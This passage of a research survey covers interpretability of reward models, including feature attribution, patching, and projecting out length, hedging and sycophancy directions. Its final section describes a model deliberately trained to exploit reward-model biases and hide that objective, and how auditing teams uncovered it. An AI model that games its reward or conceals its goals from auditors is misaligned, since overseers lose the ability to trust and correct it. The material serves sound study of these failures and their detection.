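Each feature contributes to the score its activation times its alignment with the reward head, w·d_i. The alignment is the same for every text, so a researcher needs to calculate it only once.

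Suppose a reward model gives 4.0 to a sound, polished proof and 3.9 to an equally polished proof with a gap. Three features are active, and someone has already named them. All the numbers are invented.

| Part of the score | Alignment | Activation, sound proof | Contribution, sound proof | Activation, flawed proof | Contribution, flawed proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Orderly layout" | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 2 | 1.0 |
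| "Sound argument" | 1.2 | 2 | 2.4 | 2 | 2.4 |
| "Unjustified step" | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Constants | | | 0.4 | | 0.4 |
| Error | | | 0.2 | | 0.6 |
| Score | | | 4.0 | | 3.9 |

The sound-argument feature adds 2.4 points to both proofs, so it contributes nothing to the sound proof's lead, and its name is probably wrong. Because it supplies 2.4 of the sound proof's 4 points, someone who looked only at that proof would conclude that the model mainly rewards sound arguments. The only feature that favors the sound proof is "unjustified step", which gives it a lead of 0.5, and the error cancels 0.4 of that.

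Even an autoencoder that reconstructs activations well on average can miss most of a small lead, because training penalizes errors equally in all 4,096 directions, but only the error along w affects the score.

The equation also holds only for features of the final activation. Later layers can amplify, cancel or redirect a feature from an earlier layer, so its alignment with w does not measure its contribution to the score. Nadaf describes the feature breakdown as a high-priority next experiment and reports no results for it.

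### Sparse autoencoders on reward models

Other researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to reward models, mostly to study safety and robustness. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 comparisons from two safety datasets. They then fitted autoencoders with 16,384 features to activations three quarters of the way through the networks. For each feature, they added up its activations over all chosen answers (H⁺) and all rejected answers (H⁻), and calculated

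s = (H⁺ − H⁻) / (H⁺ + H⁻ + C)

The constant C prevents rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then read passages that activated the features with the largest positive or negative s, and rated each feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. The researchers kept the 32 features rated 5.

To test these features, Shi and colleagues flipped the labels of the 5% of training pairs in which the features most strongly favored the chosen answer, then retrained the smaller model. Its accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs fell from 92.3% to 71.8%, while its accuracy on chat pairs stayed at about 90%. When they flipped a random 5% instead, safety accuracy was 92.8%. The features are evidently useful for selecting comparisons that teach a reward model about safety, but the experiment doesn't measure how much they contribute to a score.

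Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model in which each feature's contribution to the score can be calculated exactly. They trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using 50 million passages of web text, and discarded the layers above it. They then added a linear head and trained it and the lower layers on about 80,000 preference pairs. The head takes the feature activations as its input, so the score is a weighted sum of them with no error term. In the version built from an 8-billion-parameter model, at most 192 of the 65,536 features are active at once, so each score has at most 192 terms.

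That version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an ordinary Skywork model with nearly twice as many parameters. GPT-4o named the features based on passages that activated them in a separate preference dataset. For example, "calculations and programming" has a positive weight and "harmful actions and advice" has a negative one. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant, it raised the scores of preferred answers to safety prompts and left other scores almost unchanged.

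*Preference Instability in Reward Models* studies why small changes in wording can reverse a preference, using features without naming them. It tests four reward models on comparisons from Anthropic's harmlessness data and on true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions. The researchers started with pairs that a model ranked correctly and had GPT-4o reword the parts that affected the score most. In a separate test, they added a warning to the better answer and an endorsement to the worse one. On the harmlessness pairs, rewording reversed 41% of one Skywork model's correct preferences, and the added warnings and endorsements reversed 36%.

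A small classifier distinguished reworded harmlessness pairs from the originals with 94.6% accuracy using that model's features, but with only 50.9% using the activations themselves. The researchers selected the 200 features whose average activation rose most when the text changed. Suppressing these restored 29.5% of the preferences that rewording had reversed, but also reversed 14.2% of the correct preferences on unaltered pairs.

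Choosing features by how they respond avoids relying on labels that may be wrong, but it doesn't show what the features represent. The study's definition of instability assumes that people would still prefer the same answer after the change. But a hurried rater might well trust an answer more if it ends with a sentence calling it safe, so a feature that responds to such sentences could be helping the model predict what raters will believe.

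Before any changes, the two Skywork models preferred the true answer in only 28.4% of the TruthfulQA pairs. This could be because the models predict the beliefs of misinformed raters, because they respond to surface cues, or because some answers are mislabelled. Answers were labelled false using an automatic measure of their similarity to reference answers, which could introduce errors.

### The naming problem

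To name a feature, a person or a language model usually reads the passages that activate it and describes what they have in common. If the passages are careful encyclopedia entries and clear derivations, the reader may call the feature "accurate". But such passages also sound accurate, so a feature that responds to exact figures and a confident tone could be active on the same passages and get the same name.

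The reader's limits add to the problem, because someone who cannot check a passage can only report that it seems accurate, as a rater does. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4o's safety ratings were identical to human ratings for over 80% of 500 random features. This is reassuring for safety, because people can often recognize a dangerous instruction by reading it. For correctness, however, a person and a language model might agree on a feature's name because both miss the same errors.

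Some published feature names look doubtful. Zhang and colleagues call one feature "ethical considerations", but one of the three passages they give for it is a polite offer to answer further questions. In the study by Shi and colleagues, GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that engages in or promotes harm, yet the feature was more active in the chosen answers (s = +0.59). It may respond to the topic of harm, which also comes up in refusals. Nadaf found directions for confidence and hedging by contrasting texts. Although confidence and hedging are opposites, both directions point partly along Skywork's reward head (cosine similarities of 0.26 and 0.25), so they may share some property that neither name describes.

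Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, examined a set of features that would naturally be named "good reasoning", and showed why that name is misleading. They took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from a reinforcement learning dataset, ran Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary language model, on them, and trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations. When they kept only the features that best distinguished the two groups, the solutions formed clean clusters. The silhouette score, which is near 0 for overlapping groups and 1 for perfectly separate ones, was 0.79 with the selected features and 0.005 with all 16,384.

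Control tests suggested a different explanation. A classifier that used only words and short phrases distinguished the groups with an AUROC of 0.75 on new texts. Another, which used only length, whether the reasoning section was closed and whether the final answer was in a box, had an average AUROC of 0.70. A boxed answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the low-reward ones. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly reflect whether a solution is complete. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text did not separate the groups at all, so the clusters also depended on fitting this dataset.

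Even "completeness" may be the wrong name for the feature. The 0.70 had a standard deviation of 0.20, and removing cues about the answer's format from the text barely affected the word-based classifier, so the wording must carry other information, perhaps about the problem's topic or difficulty. A more direct test would use complete solutions that are wrong and correct solutions that stop just before the boxed answer. A completeness feature should be more active on the complete wrong solutions, while a feature for good reasoning should be more active on the unfinished correct ones.

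The same kind of test for a reward-model feature named "accurate" requires disagreement cases. Suppose the feature has these average activations on the 1,000 invented answers used earlier.

| Answer | Number | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| Right and convincing | 600 | 3.0 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | 300 | 0.4 |
| Wrong but convincing | 80 | 2.8 |
| Right but unconvincing | 20 | 0.6 |

Its average is 2.9 over all right answers and 0.9 over all wrong ones, so "accurate" looks like a good name. But it is much more active on convincing errors than on unconvincing truths. Comparing groups that differ in only one respect separates the two influences:

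effect of correctness = ½[(3.0 − 2.8) + (0.6 − 0.4)] = 0.2

effect of convincing the rater = ½[(3.0 − 0.6) + (2.8 − 0.4)] = 2.4

"Convincing" would be a better name. If the feature were equally active on polished proofs with obvious blunders, "polished" would be better still.

Multiplying these effects by the feature's alignment gives its contributions to a and b, the score's weights on correctness and rater belief. With an alignment of 0.5, the feature adds 0.1 to a and 1.2 to b. Summing the contributions of every feature and the error term gives a and b for the whole score. The calculation needs answers labeled for both correctness and rater belief, but it doesn't need the features' names.

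### Reward models that are readable by design

Designers can try to avoid the naming problem by choosing the inputs to the score in advance. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) started with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn it into a rubric of 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. A language model grades each answer on the 89 criteria that were most useful for the experiments, and the score is a weighted sum of the grades.

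To set the weights, the researchers had the same language model read the constitution and rank answers by how well they followed it. They then found the weights that best predicted these rankings. They did this separately for three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B.

The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Even so, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, though it was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. An incentive like this could easily go unnoticed in an ordinary reward model, but here Gaebler and colleagues could see it and add a penalty. They then fine-tuned models on the highest-scoring answers. With the penalty, the models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user said they liked or disliked it, including for kinds of text left out of training.

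The sign of a fitted weight can mislead. Each weight gives the effect of one grade when the other 88 stay the same. If two criteria overlap, one may get a positive weight that partly offsets a large negative weight on the other, even though the rankings penalize both. Gemma also supplied the grades and the rankings for its own reward model, so any tendency to confuse agreeable answers with good ones could affect both.

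How the grader applies a criterion also matters. The first version of the sycophancy criterion looked for features such as praise, which a good poem may deserve. Gaebler and colleagues rewrote it so that the grader gets a new answer to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and checks whether the judgement changes. Both versions had the same name, but only the rewritten one tests whether the user's opinion influenced the answer.

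Correctness raises the same difficulty. If a language model grades accuracy by reading an answer, the grade reflects whether the answer looks correct to that model. A grader that misses a gap in a proof will give the proof full marks for accuracy, and the weighted sum will reward a convincing error. The weights therefore show how much each input counts toward the score, but they don't establish what the input measures.

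A rubric can still restrict what a reward model learns. In another experiment, Gaebler and colleagues changed a growing share of hiring preferences to favor stereotypical jobs for men and women. Models trained with ordinary reward models became more stereotyped, while those trained with the rubric changed little. The rubric had a criterion for treating people differently by gender, but it could not record which gender benefited. Similarly, a rubric with no criterion for persuasiveness cannot reward it directly, although it can reward persuasive errors that mislead the grader on other criteria.

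*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the final activation into two lists of numbers, called causal and non-causal factors. The reward head uses only the causal factors. A second head is trained to predict preferences from the non-causal factors, while the rest of the network is trained to make those predictions fail. A decoder is also trained to rebuild the original activation from both lists, which discourages the network from discarding information.

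This model agreed with human raters on 72.3% of dialogue pairs, compared with 70.6% for a standard reward model. To test for sycophancy, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected training answers, then tested the models on dialogue in which 30% of answers began with it. Compared with normal training, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for the standard model but only 1.7 points for theirs. But the phrase is a surface cue and does not involve agreeing with anyone's opinion. It also helped predict preferences in the altered training data, so nothing in the objective marked it as irrelevant. The improvement may come from a penalty that limits how much information the causal factors hold.

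"Causal" in this design means sufficient for predicting human preferences. If raters approve a flawed proof because it is convincing, whatever makes it convincing helps predict their choice, so it counts as causal. The design can filter out cues that do not predict preferences, but it does not train the network to favor correctness over rater belief. Separating those two would require a second set of labels. For example, designers could train one list of factors to match an answer key and the other to match raters' verdicts, with enough cases where the key and the verdicts disagree to distinguish them.

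## Intervening on correctness and persuasiveness

Splitting a score into contributions shows what adds up to it, but not what would happen if one part were different. To find that out, a researcher has to change an activation and rerun the rest of the network. Unlike a probe, such an intervention can in principle change a reward model's estimate of correctness while keeping its prediction of the rater's belief the same.

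### Three ways to change an activation

Let h be the activation at one layer and one token. Activation patching replaces it with the activation h* from the same place in another run:

h → h*

effect = score after the patch − score before it

Suppose a reward model scores a sound proof in one run and a version with one faulty line in another. Copying an activation from the faulty run into the sound run tests whether the sound proof's score depends on what that activation holds. Copying in the other direction tests whether the activation is enough to raise the faulty proof's score. This method, called patching, transfers every difference the activation holds, so the result is hard to interpret if the proofs also differ in length or tone.

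Adding a direction changes only one thing, at least in intention. The researcher takes a direction v of length 1, such as the difference between the average activations for sound and faulty proofs, and moves the activation along it by an amount α:

h → h + αv

Projection removes whatever the activation has along v:

h → h − (v·h)v

After projection, every text has a reading of zero on v, so the rest of the network can no longer use that direction to tell texts apart.

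Making either edit to the last activation reveals little, because only the reward head comes after it. Adding αv changes the score by α(w·v), and projecting out v changes it by −(v·h)(w·v), apart from any rescaling before the head. A researcher could calculate both changes without rerunning the network. An edit to an earlier layer passes through the remaining layers, which may amplify it, be unaffected by it or compute something new from it.

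### Keeping predicted rater belief fixed

What separates quality from rater belief is the direct effect of correctness on the score. Let C be the network's estimate of correctness and B the predicted belief, with B₀ as its value before the edit:

direct effect of correctness = r(C = 1, B = B₀) − r(C = 0, B = B₀)

For the mixed score a·C + b·B, this equals a. If the researcher changes C and lets B respond, the score changes by a + b·ΔB, where ΔB is the change in predicted belief. Suppose a proof contains a blunder that the rater would catch, and the researcher edits the network's estimate from "wrong" to "right". The network now predicts that the rater will approve, so ΔB is 1. The score then rises by 3 points whether it depends only on belief (a = 0, b = 3) or only on quality (a = 3, b = 0).

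To measure the direct effect, the researcher needs a direction v_C for correctness and a direction v_B for rater belief, both of length 1 and both tested on disagreement cases. The first step is to remove from v_C whatever it shares with v_B:

u = v_C − (v_C·v_B)v_B

Moving an activation along u changes the reading for correctness but not the reading for belief at that layer. Later layers may still use the new estimate of correctness to revise the prediction about the rater. In each of them, the researcher therefore restores the belief reading z from the unedited run:

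h → h + (z − v_B·h)v_B

If the score still changes, correctness affects it through something other than the predicted belief that the probe measures. The table gives the predictions for the four kinds of answer, assuming the network's own estimate of correctness starts out accurate.

| Answer | Edit to correctness | Score tracks quality | Score tracks belief, which can respond | Score tracks belief, which stays fixed | Score adds up surface cues |
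|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and convincing | right → wrong | Falls | Falls if the rater would notice the error | No change | No change |
| Wrong and unconvincing | wrong → right | Rises | Rises if the rater would now approve | No change | No change |
| Wrong but convincing | wrong → right | Rises | No change | No change | No change |
| Right but unconvincing | right → wrong | Falls | No change | No change | No change |

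On disagreement cases, even the cruder edit, which changes correctness without holding the belief reading constant, should separate quality from belief, because the rater would give the same verdict whether or not the output was correct. Predicted approval could still shift slightly, for example from 90% to 95%, and holding the belief reading constant guards against this. The predictions for belief and surface cues are the same in the last two rows, so the researcher also needs the opposite edit, which changes predicted belief and keeps correctness constant. That edit should change the score only if the score depends at least partly on belief.

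A simpler version of the test is to project out the belief direction. In the earlier example, where correctness adds one point and convincing the rater adds two, this lowers a convincing wrong answer from 2 to 0 and leaves an unconvincing correct one at 1, so the correct answer now scores higher. If the score tracked only predicted rater belief, both answers would end up at 0. No published study appears to have run either version on a reward model. Published interventions change whole layers or surface cues, and are mainly useful for showing what such a test would have to get right.

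### Contributions against patching effects

Nadaf used patching to check whether the score depends on the parts of Skywork and ArmoRM that contribute most to it. For the first answer pair in each of three categories, Nadaf went through each model's 64 attention and MLP parts one at a time, replacing the part's output for the preferred answer with its output for the rejected answer and recording the change in score. The table gives the rank correlation between the size of these changes and the size of the parts' contributions. A value of 1 means that the two orderings match, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

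| Answer pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last MLP contributed 5.60 points, more than any other part, but the late MLPs had almost no effect when patched. The largest patching effect, 30.31 points, came from the first MLP. Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, arguing that other paths can make up for a missing late MLP but not for damage to the early layers.

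That explanation does not fit the last MLP, because no layer comes after it to compensate. Replacing a contribution of several points there should change the score by a similar amount. The procedure may explain the discrepancy. Nadaf measured contributions only at the last token, but copied activations position by position up to the length of the shorter text. If the preferred answer is longer, the patch never reaches its last token, and changing the last MLP's output anywhere else cannot affect the score. If the preferred answer is shorter, its last token receives an activation from partway through the other answer.

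The effect of 30.31 points should also be interpreted cautiously, since the preferred answer led by an average of only 6.4 points across all helpfulness pairs. Patching the first MLP inserts information about different words at almost every position in the answer, so the network has to score something close to garbled text. A large effect there confirms that a reward model's score depends on the words, but does not show where in the network the model evaluates them.

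With one pair per category, these correlations cannot establish how contributions and patching effects relate in general, but they make it unsafe to assume that a large contribution is a cause. A cleaner test for correctness would use two proofs of equal length that differ in one step, and patch only from that step onwards.

### Straight lines from arithmetic

Nadaf also added directions for six concepts to the activation at strengths from −2 to 2 and plotted the change in score. On Skywork the plots were straight lines, with a slope of 1.002 points per unit for the agreement direction. Nadaf takes the straightness as a strong sign that the model represents agreement as a linear direction.

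The library adds these directions at the last layer by default, and there the result follows from the formula for the reward head:

change in score = α(w·v) = α|w| cos θ

Here θ is the angle between v and w. The line is straight for any direction, even a meaningless one, and its slope divided by cos θ should be the same for every concept. For Skywork's six concepts, that ratio lies between 2.82 and 2.95. For ArmoRM it varies from 0.05 to 0.10, probably because the cosines again use the average of its 19 directions instead of a single w.

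So the curves add almost nothing to the cosines Nadaf had already calculated. Adding the same directions at layer 15 would be a real test, because the later layers could then respond in ways that can't be predicted from w.

### Removing length and hedging

The fullest set of interventions on reward models comes from Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*. They studied five models: three from the second Skywork series (with 8, 8 and 0.6 billion parameters), an 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older, weaker model based on the DeBERTa network. For each bias they found a difference-in-means direction in the last activation and projected it out. Since only the head follows, this is equivalent to replacing its weights:

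r = (w − (w·p)p)·h + b

where p is the direction, scaled to length 1. The edit changes how the head reads the activation, and leaves untouched everything the network computed beforehand.

To study length, Fein and colleagues collected a correct and an incorrect solution for each of many school mathematics problems, then had a language model pad the correct one. The padded solutions averaged 477 words, against 171 for the originals. If a score tracks quality, the correct solution should score higher than the incorrect one equally often with and without padding. The table gives the percentage of problems on which the correct solution scored higher.

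| Reward model | Short, before | Padded, before | Short, after projection | Padded, after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| Allen Institute, 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 81.9 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama, 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 75.3 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa's scores did not separate correct from incorrect short solutions, and its apparent success on the padded ones came from their length. The newer models tend to score shorter answers higher, perhaps because their developers tried to train out a preference for long ones. Projection narrowed the gap for all five models, though the improvement for Skywork-Llama was not statistically significant.

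Hedging had a larger effect. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6 points, and after projection the penalty was between −3.6 and 1.8 points. On PlausibleQA, a set of questions with plausible wrong answers, projection also made Skywork-Llama's preference for the plain correct answer over the hedged one depend much more on whether it ranked that answer first. Before projection, it preferred the plain version 98.8% of the time when it ranked the answer first and 87.2% when it did not. After projection, the figures were 74.3% and 23.1%. On school mathematics, the figures after projection were much closer together, at 59.9% and 50.8%.

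The model's activations therefore contained information that could be used to match confidence to its own ranking, and a blanket penalty on hedging had hidden most of that information. But the ranking could follow either correctness or what a rater would think correct, so this result doesn't favor either hypothesis.

Projection also reduced preferences for answers in certain positions, though less consistently. Removing the length, position and hedging directions together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from about 70% to 69%. Fein and colleagues then had each model choose the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems. Removing length raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa.

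### Agreement with a mistaken user

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added to each question a sentence in which the user proposes an answer. They kept questions on which the reward model scored the right answer highest when the user gave no opinion. When the user proposed a wrong answer, the models scored that answer highest on 24% to 63% of these questions.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong user | Agrees with a right user |
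|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Allen Institute, 8B | 58% | 100% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama, 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8B | 24% | 96% |

Next they built a direction from answers that agree with the user and answers that do not, and projected it out. Across five models and four sets of questions, agreement with wrong users fell in 17 of 20 combinations. In all 17, the models also became less likely to accept correct suggestions on questions they otherwise got wrong. On one set of questions, for instance, Skywork-Qwen 8B's agreement with wrong users fell from 37% to 16%, but its acceptance of correct suggestions fell from 57% to 17%. The Allen Institute model did worst on school mathematics, where agreement with wrong users rose from 76% to 89% and acceptance of correct suggestions fell from 96% to 28%.

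Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement with the user lies along the same direction as useful signals. The lost corrections are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because when the model gets a question wrong by itself, the user's suggestion may be the only thing that leads it to prefer the right answer. Any method that removed the influence of users' suggestions would therefore lose those corrections too.

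The large amount of wrong agreement that remained is more informative. After projection, the rates of agreement with wrong suggestions still ranged from 11% to 89%. A model that ignored the user completely would never agree with a wrong suggestion on these questions, because it already ranked the right answer first.

A second test points to the same problem. Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the last activation, projected out the direction it had found, and trained another. In every model, the first classifier detected padded answers with an AUROC of at least 0.84 and hedged answers with at least 0.81. The second did much worse, so one direction held most of the information about each flaw. But even the first classifier reached only 0.49 to 0.77 when separating agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one. An edit to the head can't penalize only agreement with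 wrong users if the activation barely distinguishes the two cases.

Agreement with the user is the hardest case for telling quality from rater belief, because it is evidence for both. Users are often right, so a network that estimates correctness should give their opinions some weight. A network that predicts the rater should do the same, because a rater who shares the user's opinion will approve of an answer that repeats it. Repeating the user's words could also be a surface cue that raises the reward by itself.

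A score that tracks quality could still favor a user's wrong answer. Suppose a network gives the right answer a probability of 40% and three others 20% each. It has learned that users are right 60% of the time and spread their errors evenly. When a user proposes one of the wrong answers, Bayes' rule raises that answer to 53% and lowers the right one to 24%. The mistake is reasonable, even though the network ranked the right answer first before the user spoke. If the right answer had started at 95%, it would have fallen only to 90%.

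Questions on which the reward model is already confident are more informative. If it still favors answers that agree with a wrong user, a researcher can check whether its internal estimate of correctness has changed. If the estimate moved toward the user's opinion, that would suggest the model mistakenly treated the opinion as evidence. If only the score changed, it must be tracking either predicted belief or a cue. To separate those, the prompt could attribute the wrong opinion to someone else, or have the user repeat the wrong answer in order to reject it. A model that responds to the cue might still reward the wrong answer, but one that predicts the user's verdict should not.

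### Circuits for agreement in language models

Researchers have looked for cases where a language model internally represents a claim as wrong but agrees with it anyway. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) ranked the attention heads of twelve open models by how much each head's output changed between true and false statements, and again by how much it changed between users with right and wrong opinions. The two rankings shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads.

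Pandey then silenced the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B. The model's rate of agreeing with users' false beliefs rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads carry a signal that a claim is wrong, which makes the model less likely to agree with the user, though the model often agrees anyway.

This is the closest published analogue to a reward model that detects an error and still gives the output a high score. But the model judges statements just as well without the heads, which is odd if they detect errors. Other parts of the model may also detect errors, or the heads may carry something narrower, such as a readiness to contradict. Qwen3-8B's accuracy also stayed the same, but it was at 50%, which is chance for true-or-false judgments, so the result can't reveal any damage.

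*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studied multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly without a hint but incorrectly with one. The hints included a user's opinion, a false record of the model's earlier answer and an irrelevant fact about a wrong option. In three models, resetting eight attention heads to their outputs without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of these changes, compared with at most 8% for random heads. The heads had only a modest effect on free-form answers.

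Turning down attention to the hint had the same drawback as the projection by Fein and colleagues, because it weakened the effect of right and wrong hints alike. In Gemma-2-2b, reducing this attention to a tenth removed 75% of the errors that wrong hints added and 76% of the accuracy that right hints added.

One of their prompts helps separate the explanations for agreement. The user says they know nothing about the topic and are almost certainly wrong, then names an option. The model chose that option on 71% of 80 questions, compared with 14% without the hint. Such an opinion is hardly evidence about the answer and is a poor guide to what anyone would approve of, so the model seems to respond to the mention of the option itself. The same prompt would be easy to try on a reward model.

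Language models that act as judges are closer to reward models because they also grade answers. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, added cues such as a claim about the author or about other reviewers' opinions, and found directions along which the cues moved three judges' activations. Adding a cue's direction to the activation for an unbiased answer reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it from the activation for a biased answer brought the score back to near normal. Random directions of equal length had at most a tenth of the effect. Directions for other biases had less than half the effect of the matching direction but well over twice the effect of a random one, so the biases share some internal mechanisms.

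One cue concerns rater belief directly. A note that 87% of reviewers had found an answer unhelpful lowered the score from the judge based on Llama-3.1-8B by 1.56 points out of 10 on average. But a note that 92% had found it helpful also lowered the score, by 0.46 points. A judge that predicted what raters think should have raised the score in the second case. Perhaps this judge treats any such note as a sign of a poor answer.

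None of these networks has a reward head or was trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. The language models choose an answer, and the judges write a number from 1 to 10 as text. Their circuits suggest where to look in a reward model built from a similar network, but reward training could connect the same attention heads to the score differently, or not at all.

### What can go wrong, and what to do about it

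An edit can produce an activation that no real text would, and the network's response then reveals little about how it normally works. A reward model's output doesn't show when this has happened, because the model returns a number however strange its activations are. Xu and colleagues at least rejected edits that stopped their judges from writing valid scores, but the edit strengths they chose still ranged from 2 to 76.

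Nadaf's library flags patched activations that lie far from ordinary ones, measuring distance relative to the usual variation in each direction. Its default threshold is 2, but in 4,096 dimensions an ordinary activation from a normal distribution lies about 64 from the average on this scale, so without further rescaling the check would flag nearly everything. A better threshold would be based on the distances of real answers that were not used to estimate the distribution. Small edits, and patches between texts that differ in one line, also reduce the risk of producing unusual activations.

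Backup pathways create the opposite problem: editing an important component has no effect. Replacing the shared heads' outputs with their averages weakened resistance to users in a small model but not in Pandey's models with 70 billion parameters. In those larger models, copying the heads' outputs from runs with a correct opinion into runs with a wrong one still had a large effect, as did projecting out a direction. A researcher who silences one head in a reward model and sees no change should silence groups of heads together and test whether restoring them is enough to recover the score.

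The direct-effect test is especially vulnerable to directions that carry two properties. Suppose the correctness and belief directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3. Moving 3 units along the correctness direction then raises predicted belief by 0.9 units, so a score that tracks only belief will rise as if correctness had a direct effect. Subtracting the overlap solves this only if the belief direction is accurate.

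Fein and colleagues found a similar overlap when they removed directions for stated confidence. They measured the correlation between the confidence level a model preferred and the correctness of its ranking. Full projection raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen 8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama, apparently because the directions also held useful information about when to be confident. Half-strength projection avoided this drop. The researcher can estimate the correctness and belief directions from equal numbers of all four kinds of answer, then check after every edit that only the intended probe's reading has changed.

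A score that changes with correctness while the belief probe's reading is held fixed may still track predicted rater belief. For example, a reward model might predict the share of raters who will approve, where a fifth of the raters are experts. If the probe mostly captures what novices think, the predicted expert verdict can still change while the probe's reading is held fixed. An edit to correctness would then change the score through that prediction, and the researcher would mistake this for a direct effect. The researcher could catch the mistake by testing errors that even the experts miss, because a score that tracks quality should still respond to them.

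It also helps to write down in advance which results would count against each explanation. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of this kind of research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note recent calls for reproducible and falsifiable claims. Gupta and colleagues set passing thresholds for several of their tests beforehand and reported which thresholds they missed.

Removing one bias from the score can also lead a language model trained against it to exploit another. Lamparth and colleagues saw this when a penalty on length led to overconfident answers. Similarly, after a researcher projects out a direction for persuasiveness, the model might learn to convince raters in ways the direction didn't capture. Choosing the best of 64 answers tests an edited score somewhat, but the model that wrote them has not adapted to that score. A stronger check is to train a language model against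 the edited score, then have people with enough time and tools count how many of its new answers are wrong but convincing.

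## Testing the methods on models with a known target

Researchers need to know how often a method errs before they can trust its result on a reward model whose target is unknown. Suppose a method correctly classifies 90% of the models that track rater belief. If it misclassifies only 10% of the models that track quality, then, starting from even odds, a result of "rater belief" raises the probability that a model tracks belief to 90%. If it misclassifies 60% of them, the probability rises only to 60%. Researchers can't measure these two rates on ordinary reward models, because they don't know what those models' scores track.

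Researchers usually solve this problem by building model organisms, which are models trained to have a known property. The "Bob" models, trained to follow a fixed wrong rule, are a simple example. Later studies have used more elaborate model organisms to test whole investigations rather than single probes.

### A model that caters to reward models

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it expected reward models to score highly, even when users would not want it. They invented 52 reward model biases, such as favoring recipes with chocolate and penalizing advice to see a doctor, and trained the model on synthetic documents that described these biases as the findings of an Oxford study. They then used example answers and reinforcement learning to train it to exploit 47 of the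 biases and to hide this objective when questioned.

After training on 47 of the biases, the model also exploited the other five much more often, which it would have had no reason to do if it had only picked up 47 habits. It also adopted new biases described in a news article in the prompt, and did so more when the article attributed them to reward models than to other judges, such as academic reviewers. Without the synthetic documents, the same training produced much less of this behavior. The model therefore seems to have used information about what its grader rewards, much as a reward model that tracks rater belief would use information about raters.

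Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Marks and colleagues had trained it. They had to explain one odd habit, ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and list related behaviors. To succeed, a team had to trace the habit to the supposed biases of reward models and identify more than 90% of them.

| Team | Access | Route to the objective | Researcher-hours until discovery |
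|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | A sparse autoencoder feature | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Autoencoder features and answers begun by the team | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no autoencoders | Answers begun by the team, then keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI assistant with potentially concerning behaviors and looked at which features were active. One feature responded to text about reward-model biases, and the team found the synthetic documents through the passages that activated it most strongly. These documents made up only 1 in 10,000 sequences in the pretraining data given to the team.

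Marks and colleagues later found that a simpler method would also have worked. They ran a semantic search with Team 1's sentence as the query. The search used a small separate model to rank texts by similarity of meaning, and a synthetic document came 20th. Because the search never used the model under investigation, Team 1's success is weak evidence that the autoencoder revealed something hidden inside that model.

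Other tests favored the autoencoder. When the researchers used an example of biased behavior, such as a recipe with misplaced chocolate, the search usually failed, but features related to reward-model biases were still active. Changing these features also greatly affected biased text. But for some biases, strengthening the feature made the biased text less likely, and the researchers could not explain why.

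The game cannot provide an error rate. It used only one model, which had the objective, so no team could have raised a false alarm about a model without it. The objective was also probably easier to find because the synthetic documents stated it in words, whereas an ordinary reward model learns about its raters only from their choices.

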